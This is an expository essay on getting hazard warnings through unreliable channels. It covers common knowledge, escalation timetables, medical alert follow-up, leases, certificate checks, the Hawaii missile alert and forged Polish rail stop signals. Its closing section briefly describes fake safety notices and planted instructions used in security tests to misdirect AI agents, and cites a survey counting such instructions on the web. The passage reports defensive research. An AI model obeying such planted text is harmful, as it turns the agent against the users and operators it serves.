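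General A sends the message "attack at dawn", and it arrives. A doesn't know that, so B sends an acknowledgement. Now B doesn't know whether the acknowledgement arrived, and without it A won't attack, so A has to acknowledge the acknowledgement, and so on. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, prove that no finite number of messages is enough. In plain steps, the argument goes as follows:

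1. Suppose some procedure does work. Of all the ways it can end in an attack, take the one with the fewest delivered messages.
2. That number can't be zero, because generals who have heard nothing have no plan and stay in camp.
3. Now suppose that the enemy captures the messenger carrying the last delivered message, and any messenger sent after him.
4. The sender of that message can't tell the difference, so the sender still attacks.
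5. The procedure guarantees that the generals attack together, so the other general must attack too, without having received the message.
6. The generals have now attacked with one fewer delivered message than the minimum, which is a contradiction. No such procedure exists.

Halpern and Moses trace the difficulty to common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Each delivered message adds at most one level. They prove that a joint attack requires common knowledge, and that when any message may be lost, communication can't make anything common knowledge that wouldn't have been so without it. The same is true if every message eventually arrives but with no limit on the delay.

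The theorem rules out only the endless series, and with it any guarantee that the generals will attack together. They can still reach any finite number of levels if enough messages get through. B can know about the plan after one message, and A can know that B knows after one acknowledgement. Halpern and Moses also point out that the generals could use a procedure that works with high probability. For example, A could decide to attack at dawn whatever happens and send three messengers separately. If each has a 10% chance of being captured, A attacks alone once in 1,000 times. A has to accept that risk because further messages can't remove it entirely.

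Most warnings don't require joint action. A truck driver can stop, and a road crew can leave a bridge, without knowing whether anyone else has heard. The risk arises when one person's safe action depends on another's. Suppose two cars are approaching a one-lane bridge from opposite ends. The sender could tell the southbound driver to wait and the northbound driver to go, but both could die if the southbound driver misses the message. Telling both to wait is safe no matter who hears it. The sender should look for instructions that are safe for each person to follow alone, and then concentrate on making delivery very likely.

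### An escalation timetable for 20 recipients

Suppose 20 people need a warning and the channel loses 10% of messages, each independently. A single send reaches any given person with probability 0.9, but it reaches all 20 with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. After three sends to everyone, the probability that a given person has received nothing is 0.1³, or 0.001, and the probability that all 20 have the warning is 0.999²⁰, or about 98%.

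The sender doesn't know who missed the warning, because acknowledgements get lost too. If the channel loses 10% of warnings and 10% of acknowledgements, a warning and its acknowledgement both get through 81% of the time. The table assumes that recipients acknowledge every copy, that the sender repeats the warning only to those who have not answered, and that a phone call gets through 90% of the time and needs no separate acknowledgement.

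| Minute | Step | Average number without the warning | Average number who seem silent | Chance that all 20 have it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Send to all 20 | 2 | 3.8 | 12% |
| 1 | Resend to the silent | 0.2 | 0.72 | 82% |
| 2 | Resend again | 0.02 | 0.14 | 98% |
| 3 | Phone anyone still silent | 0.002 | 0.014 | 99.8% |

After the third send, only about one in seven of the recipients who haven't replied has missed the warning. The rest received it, but their replies were lost. The sender should still phone all of them, because a needless call does less harm than a missed warning. If a call fails too, the next step is to contact someone nearby who can go and check on the recipient.

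Every repeat of a warning should carry the same warning number. Saltzer and colleagues note that when a program retries a request, the network can't recognise the retry as a duplicate, so the programs at the ends have to. People also have trouble recognising repeats, so a crew that gets three slightly different messages about one drifting ship may look for three ships.

The planner sets the intervals by working backwards from when the hazard will arrive. If it will arrive in ten minutes and the recipients need six to get clear, the last useful warning goes out at minute four, and the timetable above just fits. At the Key Bridge, the ship struck 76 seconds after the order to the officers, which would have left time for one repeat and no phone calls. With so little time, the sender should use every channel at once instead of waiting to see which one fails.

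### When every repeat fails together

The 98% figure assumes that losses are independent. Suppose instead that all 20 radios rely on one mast that is down 2% of the time, and that each outage outlasts all three sends. The probability that a given person misses every send rises from 0.001 to about 0.021. The chance of reaching everyone falls only to 96%, but when the mast is down, nobody receives the warning. More repeats during the outage would not help, so the chance of reaching everyone cannot exceed 98%.

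If the mast accounted for all of the 10% loss, sending the warning three times would be no better than sending it once, because all three sends would reach everyone 90% of the time and no one otherwise. Repetition failed in the same way for the controller in Karlsruhe who tried to prevent the Überlingen collision by repeatedly phoning Zurich on a dead line.

A second channel fixes this only if it doesn't fail for the same reason. With the mast down 2% of the time, adding three phone attempts per person, each with an independent 10% chance of failure, raises the chance of reaching all 20 to about 99.96%. Mobile phones that use an antenna on the same mast wouldn't help when it was down. Two channels can also share a power supply or an out-of-date contact list, so the planner should work out what single failure would disable both, then test the answer by switching that thing off.

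A shared failure also overloads the next step of the timetable. In the table, the person making phone calls at minute three usually has nobody to call. If the mast is down, they must call all 20 people, which could take longer than the time budget allows. The sender can save time by checking how many recipients have replied. If losses were independent, at least half the recipients would stay silent after the first send in only about one in 600 warnings. When that many are silent, the channel has probably failed, and the sender should immediately switch to the second one and ask several people to share the calls.

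### Alerts that doctors opened and did not follow up

In the sums, a recipient who has the warning counts as safe. The best evidence that this is too optimistic comes from medicine, where researchers can check in the records what each recipient did. *Timely Follow-Up of Abnormal Diagnostic Imaging Test Results in an Outpatient Setting* (Singh, Thomas and colleagues, 2009) tracked electronic alerts at a Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) medical centre in Houston and its five satellite clinics. Between November 2007 and June 2008, the clinics carried out 123,638 outpatient scans and X-rays, and radiologists flagged 1,196 of them as abnormal enough to need action.

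Each flag put an alert in a window that clinicians saw when they logged on or switched between patients. The alert disappeared when someone opened it, or after two weeks, and software recorded whether it had been opened. A reviewer who didn't know whether it had been opened checked the patient's record for any response, such as a further test or a call to the patient. If there was none, the researchers phoned the clinician to ask whether anything had happened that wasn't recorded.

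Nobody opened 217 of the alerts (18.1%), and 92 (7.7%) had led to no timely follow-up after four weeks. Of those 92 missed results, 71 came from alerts that somebody had opened. Clinicians failed to follow up 7.3% of the alerts they had opened and 9.7% of those they had not, a difference that could be due to chance. The system removed an alert from the list once somebody opened it, as if no further action were needed.

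An unopened alert also usually did not mean that the patient had been forgotten. Clinicians followed up about 90% of unopened alerts, for example after reading the full report without clicking on the alert. The timetable has the same ambiguity, since most recipients who don't reply already have the warning.

About two-thirds of the missed results involved a suspected new cancer. Nine months after the tests, 26 of the 92 had led to a new diagnosis, and 11 of those were cancer. These figures may understate the harm that would have occurred without the researchers' phone calls, which prompted many of the clinicians to act.

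Among patients not admitted to hospital, only 3 of 206 results that a radiologist had also discussed with a clinician lacked timely follow-up, compared with 84 of 745 sent by alert alone. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that this is probably because radiologists phoned mainly about emergencies, which doctors would have treated quickly anyway, so the whole difference should not be credited to the phone call.

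### Two recipients were no safer than one

When a trainee, a specialist or a stand-in ordered the test, the system alerted that person and, as a safeguard, the patient's regular primary care clinician.

| | One clinician alerted (589 alerts) | Two clinicians alerted (607 alerts) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody opened the alert | 12% | 24% |
| No timely follow-up | 6.6% | 8.7% |

The study counted an alert as opened if either clinician opened it, and as followed up if either acted, so a result was missed only if both clinicians missed it. If each had independently missed 6.6% of results, both would have missed only about 0.4%, but the actual rate was about 20 times that.

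The researchers favour diffusion of responsibility as the explanation, meaning that each person who could act assumes another will. Seven of the clinicians they phoned volunteered that somebody else was responsible for the result. These remarks fit the explanation, but they are weak evidence because there were only seven and the study wasn't designed to collect them.

The two groups of patients also differed from the start. Trainees worked in the clinic for only half a day to a day every two weeks, and about half of the alerts for tests they had ordered went unopened. A test with two recipients may therefore have been more likely to be missed even before the second alert was sent. The raw difference in follow-up could easily be chance (p = 0.17). After adjustment for other factors, the odds of a missed follow-up were about twice as high with two recipients, but the 95% confidence interval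 (1.06 to 3.48) only just excludes no effect. The study gives good reason to doubt that adding a recipient improves follow-up as much as the designers had counted on, though it doesn't establish that adding one makes follow-up worse.

### Later evidence on escalation

Meyer, Murphy and Singh (2016), in *Communicating Findings of Delayed Diagnostic Evaluation to Primary Care Providers*, tested an escalation procedure on actual cases. Software searched the records of about 118,400 patients for signs of possible cancer that nobody had followed up, and reviewers confirmed the delays. For 369 patients, the researchers sent the clinician a secure email. If there was still no follow-up after a week, they phoned the clinician or a nurse up to three times, and if they reached no one, they told the clinic's director.

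| Step | Cases | Followed up |
|---|---|---|
| Secure email | 369 | 41 (11%) |
| Phone call | 328 | 225 (69%) |
| Clinic director | 11 | 5 (45%) |

Altogether, 73% of these patients got follow-up, compared with 52% of similar patients whose clinicians received no messages, so the ladder clearly helped. But some of the follow-up after the phone calls would probably have happened anyway, since about half of the comparison group got it without any prompting, so the table overstates the calls' effect.

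In 92 of the 98 cases that ended without follow-up, the researchers had reached someone by phone. They escalated only when nobody answered, so they took no further step when a clinician took the call and then did nothing. Only the other six cases reached the director. Escalation should continue on schedule until the recipient has acted or has recorded a reason not to.

*Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs* (2019) examined what doctors did after opening an alert. They went straight on to view the patient's record after 208 of 616 alerts, or about a third. The share was 28% for alerts that only gave information, 47% for those that recommended a test and 55% for those that recommended a change of medication. Some of the information-only alerts may have needed no response, but the pattern supports putting the requested action in the warning.

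Deadlines seem workable too. In the European trial described in *Real time remote symptom monitoring during chemotherapy for cancer* (2021), patients reported their symptoms from home, and clinicians had 30 minutes to view a red alert and eight hours to view an amber one. They met these deadlines for 85% of red alerts and 95% of amber ones, which is a high rate for busy hospitals. But nobody viewed 506 of the red alerts within 30 minutes, so even a good service needs to pass missed alerts to a second person.

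### Many may be told, but one must be responsible

Singh and colleagues recommended that every institution publish a policy stating whether the clinician who ordered a test or the patient's regular clinician must act on an abnormal result. They also wanted alerts to stay on the screen until someone had signed them and stated what they had done. Both proposals apply well beyond hospitals. A warning can go to everyone who might need it, but it should name one recipient as responsible for making sure it is acted on, and the others should be able to see who that is.

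When several people are in danger, each of them still has to escape, but the named person is responsible for checking that they all have. On the Key Bridge, this would have meant giving one officer the job of getting an answer from the road crew while the others dealt with the traffic.

A single named person may be asleep or on another call, so the warning also needs a named deputy and a time at which the job passes to them. The two generals problem applies to this handover, because the two people can't both be certain at every moment who has the job. The first person should therefore keep the job until the deputy's acceptance arrives, and the deputy should start work as soon as they send it. If the acceptance gets lost, both of them will phone the road crew, which wastes a few seconds but is better than having nobody phone, as could happen if the first person gave up the job on sending the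 request and that message got lost.

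## Letting no one act without current hazard information

A gate requires each actor to show that it has the current hazard information before it acts. If a warning gets lost, the actor waits, and nobody has to work out who missed it. With escalation, the sender has to chase every recipient who hasn't answered. The gate can be a controller, a barrier or software, including software that checks an AI agent's tool calls.

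### Why silence is not permission

The theory behind gates is the Knowledge of Preconditions principle, which Yoram Moses describes in *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action* (2016). If an actor may do something only when a condition holds, the actor must know that the condition holds. For example, if drivers may enter a bridge only when no ship is about to hit it, they must know that no ship is about to hit it before they enter, even when none is coming.

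To state this formally, let φ be the condition, α the action and *i* the actor. Write doesᵢ(α) for "*i* is doing α" and Kᵢφ for "*i* knows φ". The principle is:

> If doesᵢ(α) ⇒ φ in every possible situation, then doesᵢ(α) ⇒ Kᵢφ in every possible situation.

"Knows" has a technical meaning here. An actor's local state is all the information it can use to decide what to do. The actor knows φ if φ is true in every possible situation that would leave it in the same local state, so even a barrier or a ten-line program can know things. Moses also assumes that the local state completely determines whether the actor acts. The proof is short:

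1. Suppose a driver enters the bridge without knowing that it is safe.
2. By the definition of knowledge, there is another possible situation in which the driver has the same information but the bridge is unsafe.
3. The driver's information determines what the driver does, so the driver enters in that situation too.
4. Drivers therefore sometimes enter an unsafe bridge, which breaks the rule.

A driver who has heard nothing cannot tell whether there is no hazard or the warning got lost. If drivers go ahead whenever they have heard nothing, some will eventually drive onto an unsafe bridge. They can safely take silence to mean there is no hazard warning only if every warning arrives within a known time. On a network that always delivers messages within one second, a second of silence shows that no warning had been sent when that second began.

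A gate can only ensure that the actor has every warning issued up to the moment of the check. It cannot make a driver certain that a bridge is safe, because there may be a ship that nobody has noticed. Monitors still have to detect the hazard, and the actor's information starts going out of date as soon as the check is done.

Most real safety rules tolerate a small risk. In *Probably Approximately Knowing*, Zamir and Moses (2020) extend the principle to rules that require a condition to hold with at least a certain probability when someone acts. Under an independence assumption that they think holds in most practical cases, they prove that the actor's average confidence in the condition when it acts equals the probability that the condition holds at those moments. So if the condition holds with probability 1 − ε², the actor must be at least 1 − ε confident in at least a fraction 1 − ε of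 the cases where it acts. For a rule that allows one failure in 10,000, ε is 0.01, so actors must be at least 99% confident at least 99% of the times they act.

Some decisions can still be reckless even when the average is good. In one of their examples, Alice and Bob try to fire at the same moment. Alice sends Bob two messages, each with a 10% chance of getting lost. Bob fires if he receives either, and he replies "yes" if he did or "no" if he didn't. His reply also has a 10% chance of getting lost. Alice fires regardless of what she hears back. They fire together 99% of the time, but in 0.9% of cases Alice has received a "no" and fires knowing that Bob won't.

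A gate that stopped Alice after a "no" would raise the success rate of her shots from 99% to about 99.9%. It would not prevent any successful shots, since Bob was not going to fire anyway. A stricter gate that required a "yes" would keep her from ever firing alone, but it would also stop her in 10% of the cases in which Bob fired. Most hazard gates have to be strict, so false stops are a major drawback.

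### Airport information letters

Before calling the controller at a busy airport, pilots listen to a recording called the automatic terminal information service (ATIS), which gives the weather, the runway in use and any important closures. Each recording has a letter, from Alpha to Zulu. Pilots quote the letter on first contact to show which recording they have heard, for example "Information Sierra received".

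The FAA's *Automatic Terminal Information Service Procedures* requires a new recording whenever official weather arrives, even if no values have changed. A change of runway, a report of worse braking or a new notice also requires one. If the pilot quotes the current recording's letter, the controller can leave out whatever the recording covers. If the pilot gives no letter, the controller asks the pilot to confirm receipt of the current information. If the pilot can't receive the recording, the controller reads out the essentials. Under older FAA guidance, controllers also gave the information to pilots who quoted an outdated letter.

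The check takes about a second, and a pilot who fails it gets the missing information instead of a refusal. Controllers also announce each change of letter on all the appropriate frequencies, so pilots who have already checked in hear about it.

The letter shows only that the pilot has received the recording. Air Canada 759's crew had twice received notice of the closed runway at San Francisco, and this check would not have revealed that they had forgotten the closure. The letters also repeat. With one recording an hour, each letter is reused after 26 hours, so a pilot with yesterday's recording could occasionally pass the check. Software can avoid this by using numbers that never repeat.

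### Version numbers for drone flights

Drone operators face a stricter gate under F3548, a standard for drone traffic management from the standards body ASTM (2022). Each operator uses a service supplier, and the suppliers share a register of planned flights. Suppose operator A has already registered an inspection flight, and operator B wants to make a delivery nearby:

1. B's supplier asks the register which flights overlap the planned airspace and times, and learns of A's flight.
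2. B's supplier asks A's supplier for the details, which include the flight's current version number.
3. B's supplier changes its plan to avoid A, then submits the plan to the register with A's version number.
4. If A's flight has changed in the meantime, or a third flight has appeared, B's numbers are out of date or incomplete, and the register refuses the plan.
5. Otherwise, the register accepts B's flight, gives it a version number of its own and lists the suppliers that have subscribed to the area. B's supplier then notifies them.

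The fourth step prevents two operators planning at the same moment from both registering without knowing about each other, because the second to try won't have the first one's number. In a test report from InterUSS, an open-source project for this kind of register, an attempt to register an overlapping flight without the number failed as it should. The reply listed the conflicting flights, so the operator learns from the refusal what it has missed, as with the airport letters.

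B's supplier also subscribes to the area, so it receives notice of later changes. The gate covers everything up to registration, and ordinary warnings cover the rest of the flight.

The gate has three important gaps. The register checks that B's supplier has A's details, but not that the two routes are apart. Airspace closures are a separate kind of entry, called constraints, and the register requires their version numbers only from suppliers that have taken on processing them. An operator whose supplier doesn't process constraints could therefore pass the gate without knowing about a closure around a fire. The register also can't physically stop anyone from launching an unregistered drone.

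The standard is still developing. The FAA's *UFT Final Report*, on a field test of drone traffic management, called for more work on gaps such as "availability arbitration", which concerns suppliers that have stopped responding. B can't get A's version number from such a supplier. According to ASTM's *Revision of F3548-21 Standard Specification for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)*, the next version will also deal with priority between flights and allow more conflicts where regulators permit them.

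### Permissions that expire

Letters and version numbers prove that an actor was up to date at one moment. A lease extends the protection because the actor must keep receiving renewals to continue.

*Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) developed the idea for computers that keep local copies of shared files. The server gives a computer a lease on a file for, say, 10 seconds, and the computer can use its copy during that time without checking that it is current. Anyone who wants to change the file must wait until every leaseholder has approved or its lease has expired. A computer that has crashed or lost its connection can therefore delay a change by only a few seconds.

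For a hazard, the controller renews everyone's lease while conditions are safe and stops when they aren't. Suppose trucks at a quarry may use a haul road only while they hold a 30-second lease, which the controller renews by radio every 10 seconds. The last renewal goes out at 12:00:20. At 12:00:21, a monitor detects a rockfall, and the controller stops renewing. Every lease runs out by 12:00:50, including those of trucks with dead radios. If the trucks' clocks may be half a second slow and a truck takes six seconds to stop, they will all be stationary by 12:00:56.5. In general:

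> latest stopping time = last renewal + lease term + clock error + time needed to stop

The leases take between 20 and 30 seconds to expire after detection, depending on how recently the controller renewed them.

Gray and Cheriton deduct the clock error and the message delay from the holder's side, which gives a usable term of

> t_c = max(0, t_s − (m_prop + 2m_proc) − ε)

where t_s is the term on the server's clock, m_prop is the time the message takes to travel, m_proc is the time each end takes to process it and ε is the allowance for clock error. With a 30-second lease, a total delay of one second and an allowance of half a second, a truck can rely on 28.5 seconds.

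Only some clock errors are dangerous. A truck whose clock runs slow keeps driving after its lease has expired, while one whose clock runs fast only stops early. For the controller, only a fast clock is dangerous, because it may show that all the leases have expired while some trucks are still moving.

Leases can also work without a list of recipients. In Gray and Cheriton's design, the server broadcasts one renewal to everybody for widely shared files. To change a file, the server leaves it out of the next renewal and waits until the old lease expires. A quarry could do the same for every truck on the road, including a contractor's truck that arrived that morning, provided each truck had a receiver that enforced the lease.

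The wait is especially useful when the controller can delay the hazard, which is possible with blasting but not with a drifting ship. Before blasting, the controller could stop renewing leases, wait for the last one to expire and the trucks to stop clear of the blast area, and only then allow the blast.

### Choosing the term

A shorter lease stops everyone sooner but makes false stops more likely, because each actor has fewer chances to receive a renewal. In the table, the radio is assumed to have an independent 10% chance of losing each renewal, and a renewal that arrives just as the lease runs out counts as too late.

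| Lease term | Renewed every | Renewals in a row that must get lost to stop a truck | False stops for each truck | Longest wait for leases to expire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 s | 10 s | 2 | 78 a day | 30 s |
| 30 s | 5 s | 5 | One every 6 days | 30 s |
| 60 s | 10 s | 5 | One every 13 days | 60 s |

Renewing twice as often is much better than doubling the term, because it prevents nearly all the false stops without slowing down the real ones. The extra messages usually add little traffic. Gray and Cheriton estimated that 10-second leases on a system at Stanford would produce less than 5% more server traffic than leases that never expired. Real radio losses come in bursts, though, so a quarry would have to measure its own losses before relying on the table.

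### Actors that don't notice the lease has expired

*How to do distributed locking* (Kleppmann, 2016) describes a failure that can't be ruled out by changing the length of a lease. A program obtains a lease and then freezes, perhaps because the system has paused it to free some memory. Such pauses have lasted several minutes. The lease expires and another program takes over, but the first one then resumes and acts as though it still held the lease. Checking the lease just before acting doesn't solve this, because the program can freeze between the check and the action. A message sent before the lease expires can also arrive after it has expired. Kleppmann cites an incident at the software company GitHub in which a network delayed data for about 90 seconds.

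The documentation for Apache Pekko, a toolkit for distributed programs, recommends a timeout longer than the longest expected pause. This helps, but it makes everyone wait longer, and a pause may still last longer than expected.

In Kleppmann's solution, the protected resource makes the final check. Each new lease comes with a higher number. If the first program has number 33 and the second has 34, the storage system rejects any request numbered 33 that arrives after one numbered 34. The equivalent for a hazard is a barrier that opens only for a truck with the latest warning number.

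The barrier needs to have that number, and Kleppmann's storage system receives it only when the second program writes something. The monitor must therefore send each hazard warning to the barrier as soon as it issues it. The warning still has to be delivered, but the sender now has one fixed recipient to reach and test instead of every truck that might turn up.

Leases can also show that an actor has stopped reporting. In Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines, each machine regularly updates a lease to show that it is working. According to Kubernetes' *Leases*, the central software uses the time of the last update, called a heartbeat, to judge whether the machine is available. A missing heartbeat doesn't stop the machine, which may still be running behind a broken network link. If the machine has to stop when it loses contact, it needs its own rule for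 doing so.

### Web browsers that go ahead anyway

Website certificate checking shows how one wrong default can defeat a gate. A certificate is a signed statement from a certificate authority that a particular cryptographic key belongs to a particular website. If a thief steals the matching private key, the authority revokes the certificate. A browser can check for this by downloading a list of revoked certificates or by querying the authority about the certificate it received.

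When the authority doesn't answer, browsers have generally connected anyway, because otherwise a fault at one authority would make a huge number of working websites unreachable. But a thief who wants to impersonate a website usually needs some control over the victim's network connection, and can use it to block the check, which then fails in the case it exists for. In Moses's terms, the browser treats silence as permission even though it can't distinguish a harmless outage from an attack.

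Short-lived certificates work like leases, so the browser doesn't need an answer about whether they have been revoked. If a thief steals the key the day after the authority issues the certificate, and the browser never learns of the revocation, a 90-day certificate remains usable for another 89 days, while a six-day certificate remains usable for five. The authority declines to issue another one to the thief, and the browser needs only a roughly accurate clock to tell when the old one has expired.

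Websites then depend on frequent renewal. A site that replaces its six-day certificate every three days can survive an outage of up to three days at the authority, which seems a reasonable margin. Five days is still a long time for a thief to impersonate a bank, so browser makers also have good reason to send out active warnings in the form of lists of the most dangerous revoked certificates.

### The cost of stopping by default

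Any strict gate will sometimes stop someone who could have acted safely. Moses gives the example of a cash machine that may pay only customers with enough money in their accounts. Alice has plenty, but the machine has lost its connection to the bank, so it turns her away. If it paid her without being able to check her balance, it would also have to pay someone with an empty account. The bank could relax the rule and let the machine pay out small sums when it is offline, accepting that it will lose some of that money.

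As with warnings that are usually false, whether to relax a gate depends on whether its needless stops do more harm than the accidents it prevents would. It also depends on whether the hazard could make the check fail, since a failed check is then evidence of danger, as when a thief blocks a certificate check or a fire burns through the control room's cables.

A gate also makes everyone depend on the register. When the US notice system failed in 2023, departures stopped nationwide. Most of those flights would probably have been safe, since few notices change what a particular crew does, but without the system it was hard to know which. Backup copies of the register help, as does a rule that accepts slightly old information during an outage, since a ten-minute-old list of notices is nearly as good as a new one. The organisation should set the maximum age in advance, because people under pressure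 to leave will be tempted to accept older information.

Frequent false stops are also dangerous because drivers who lose their lease 78 times a day will soon find a way to disable the receiver, and the gate will then no longer protect anyone.

Stopping is sometimes dangerous. An aircraft can't wait in midair for current information, and a truck halfway across a runway should usually keep going. The F3548 register therefore lets a drone that has strayed from its plan or can't return to it register its new position without the other flights' version numbers, because it is more important for everyone else to find out where it is.

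The best place for a gate is therefore the last point where waiting is safe, such as the line before a runway. The lease should also have enough time left for the actor to finish. If a truck needs 12 seconds to cross, the gate should let it start only if the lease has at least 12 seconds left, plus the allowance for clock error. The truck then never has to stop on the runway, and the controller still knows when the last truck will be clear.

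### When people still need a warning

A gate is enough for someone who has not yet started, can safely wait, and will finish before a new hazard is likely to appear. The drivers approaching the Key Bridge could safely wait, so the police cars blocking the road were enough warning.

People already exposed to the hazard need an active warning, and so does anyone who has less time to act than the lease lasts. If a runway collision is 8 to 11 seconds away, a 30-second lease would expire long after the crash.

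A lease can still provide a backup if its expiry triggers the right action, which for the Key Bridge crew was to leave. Suppose each of their vehicles had carried a receiver that sounded an evacuation alarm when a 30-second lease ran out. If the duty officer had stopped the renewals as soon as the dispatcher's call ended, at about 1:27:06, the alarms would have sounded by 1:27:36. That is 39 seconds before the vehicles on Span 20 had to be moving, assuming they could average 30 miles per hour. An alarm sent straight to the deck would have been up to 30 seconds faster, but if its signal had never arrived, the expiring lease would still have set off the alarms in the vehicles.

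## Keeping forged and mistaken warnings out

Any warning channel that can stop everyone can also be used to cause disruption, and an authorised sender can cause the same disruption by mistake. For example, if a bridge's evacuation alarm goes off when a signal is lost, anyone who can jam the signal can empty the bridge. An authorised sender issued a mistaken warning in Hawaii in 2018, and Polish railways have had a long series of forged ones.

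### The Hawaii missile alert

On the morning of 13 January 2018, phones across Hawaii displayed the message "BALLISTIC MISSILE THREAT INBOUND TO HAWAII. SEEK IMMEDIATE SHELTER. THIS IS NOT A DRILL." There was no missile. The state's emergency management agency had sent the alert during a drill.

*False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018) presents preliminary findings from an investigation by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which oversees the emergency functions of US communication networks. At 8:05 a.m., the night supervisor phoned the day shift, pretending to be the US military's Pacific Command, and played a recording. It began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise" but also contained the words "this is not a drill", which did not belong in the drill's script. The day supervisor, who thought the drill was for the outgoing shift, was not there to supervise it.

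One officer later wrote that they had heard "this is not a drill" but not "exercise". This officer opened a menu that listed live and test alerts together and chose the live one. The software asked "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?", the same question it asked before a test. The officer clicked "yes", and the alert went out at 8:07 without anyone else having to approve it. Phone carriers relayed it within seconds and had no discretion to question it, according to *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, the FCC's testimony to the Senate (McGinnis, 2018).

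McGinnis said that requiring a second officer's approval would have prevented the alert, because nobody else on duty believed the threat was real. That seems right, provided the second officer read the message before approving it. Staff told the state's investigator that this officer had confused drills with real events at least twice before (Oliveira, 2018, *False Ballistic Missile Alert Investigation for January 13, 2018*). This history makes the mistake less surprising, but also makes it harder to defend a system that let the officer alert the whole state alone.

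### Why the correction took 38 minutes

The agency knew about the mistake by 8:08, when the officer's phone sounded the alert. It sent the correction to the public's phones, televisions and radios at 8:45, so the widely reported figure of 38 minutes is accurate. Wiley's timeline shows what happened in between.

| Period (a.m.) | Minutes | What the agency was doing |
|---|---|---|
| 8:07–8:12 | 5 | Discovering the mistake and cancelling the alert |
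| 8:12–8:27 | 15 | Contacting counties and broadcasters, and posting on social media |
| 8:27–8:31 | 4 | Choosing a type of message and consulting the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) |
| 8:31–8:45 | 14 | Writing and sending the correction |

The cancellation at 8:12 only stopped equipment from repeating the alert. It protected people whose phones were off at 8:07, but it did not remove the alert from any phone or notify anyone that it was false. The first public announcement that the alert was false came on social media at 8:20, according to the FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency*. The governor did not share it until four minutes later because he did not know his Twitter password.

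The counties' emergency offices got a confirmed correction almost immediately. According to Oliveira's timeline, an officer told them at 8:09, over a dedicated line, that there was no threat, then called the roll to check that each had heard. Most of the public waited another 36 minutes for a correction.

Oliveira blamed part of the delay on the agency's mistaken belief that it had to consult FEMA, but staff told the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general that they knew they didn't need permission and wanted advice on the type of message (DHS OIG, *FEMA’s Oversight of the Integrated Public Alert & Warning System (IPAWS)*, 2018). The calls to FEMA took only about five minutes, and the lack of a prepared correction mattered more. The agency's planners had already seen the need for an "all clear" message, and Oliveira concluded that the delay would not have happened if the agency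 had developed one. The agency added the option to its menu 11 days after the alert.

Other places had worse software. The inspector general reported that Monterey Park, California, sent a live message instead of a test and had no way to cancel it. FEMA had recommended that software vendors include a cancel function but did not require it, and it kept no official count of mistaken alerts. In July, the FCC (2018) adopted rules to help prevent false alerts and to require reports of them.

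### Forged stop signals on Polish railways

Polish trains have a radio emergency signal called "Radio-stop", which makes nearby trains brake. On the night of 25–26 August 2023, someone transmitted it without authorization near Szczecin and stopped more than 20 trains. Traffic resumed about two and a half hours later, according to CFTS's *Unauthorized interference in railway operations causing train stoppages increases in Poland*. Further forged signals stopped trains elsewhere the next day. Security Affairs' *Poland’s authorities investigate a hacking attack on country’s railways* reported that the radio system had no encryption or authentication, so a train could not distinguish a forged signal from a real one.

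The forgeries continued. Poland's Internal Security Agency (ABW) says a 57-year-old man repeatedly used the radio-stop signal to halt trains on bridges in Wrocław for more than a year, starting in March 2024. Officers caught him trying to stop another train, according to the agency's *Mężczyzna, który zatrzymywał pociągi systemem radio-stop, ujęty na gorącym uczynku*.

The remedy is slow because every train and control post needs a suitable radio. In Radio Kraków's *PKP PLK nieuzasadnione użycie sygnałów radio stop nie generuje zagrożeń dla ludzi*, PKP PLK, the company that runs the network, put the cost at about 200 million złoty, much of it for train operators. In January 2025, Poland's infrastructure ministry told parliament that digital radio covered about 1,600 km of line and that a project for about 13,800 km was under way (Ministerstwo Infrastruktury, 2025). It expected encoding the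 stop signal to end the misuse but couldn't say when the work would be finished. Until then, the old signal has to keep working, because a train that can't receive the new one would miss a real emergency warning.

### What each defence costs

Sender authentication lets a receiver reject messages from strangers. The sender's software uses a secret key to compute a signature from the text of the warning, and the receiver checks it with a matching public key. The check fails if someone changed the text after it was signed or signed it without the secret key. The signed text should include a message number and an expiry time, or a forger could record a genuine warning and send it again the next day.

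Verifying the sender would not have prevented the false alert in Hawaii, which came from the state's own emergency management agency. FEMA's system authenticates each message, but its staff can't tell if the sender has made a mistake. Requiring a second person to approve each alert can catch mistakes, but a forger with his own transmitter can bypass that step.

Limiting what each sender can do reduces the damage from both forged and mistaken warnings. FEMA permits each authority to send only certain types of alert to a certain area, so a thief with one county's password can't alarm the whole country. A cancellation should go through the same channels as the warning and reach everyone who received it. It needs authentication just as much, because a forged all-clear could send people back into danger.

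The times in this table are assumptions for illustration.

| Defence | Would it have helped in Hawaii? | Would it have helped in Poland? | Delay to a genuine warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender authentication | No | Yes | Under 1 s if software does it |
| Second person's approval | Yes | No | 20 s if that person is in the room |
| Limits on each sender | No, because the agency was allowed to alert the state | Only with authentication | None |
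| Fast cancellation | Yes, by shortening the scare | Yes, by shortening the stop | None |

A twenty-second delay for a second approval is reasonable for a missile alert. Hawaii's checklist put the public alert among the tasks for the first five minutes, so approval would use about 7% of that time. On a runway with 8 to 11 seconds left, approval would take longer than the time available. A second approval should therefore be compulsory for a warning to a whole state, but not for a controller telling one truck to stop.

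Approval also takes much longer if the second person is away, as the day supervisor was in the Hawaii case. An agency can reduce this risk by letting any of several people approve. If three people are each reachable 95% of the time, and their absences are independent, at least one is reachable about 99.99% of the time.

### Fake notices aimed at AI agents

An AI agent has more trouble than a train telling real warnings from forged ones, because it reads both in the same context window, along with web pages, emails and files that strangers may have written. Security tests have used text disguised as a safety notice to misdirect agents. *DoomArena* (Boisvert, Bansal and colleagues, 2025), which presents a toolkit for such tests, also cites earlier work that misdirected agents with pop-ups.

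Planted instructions also exist outside the laboratory. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) cites a survey that found 15,300 of them in a crawl of 1.2 billion web addresses, or about one per 78,000. But an attacker can put one where an agent is likely to look.

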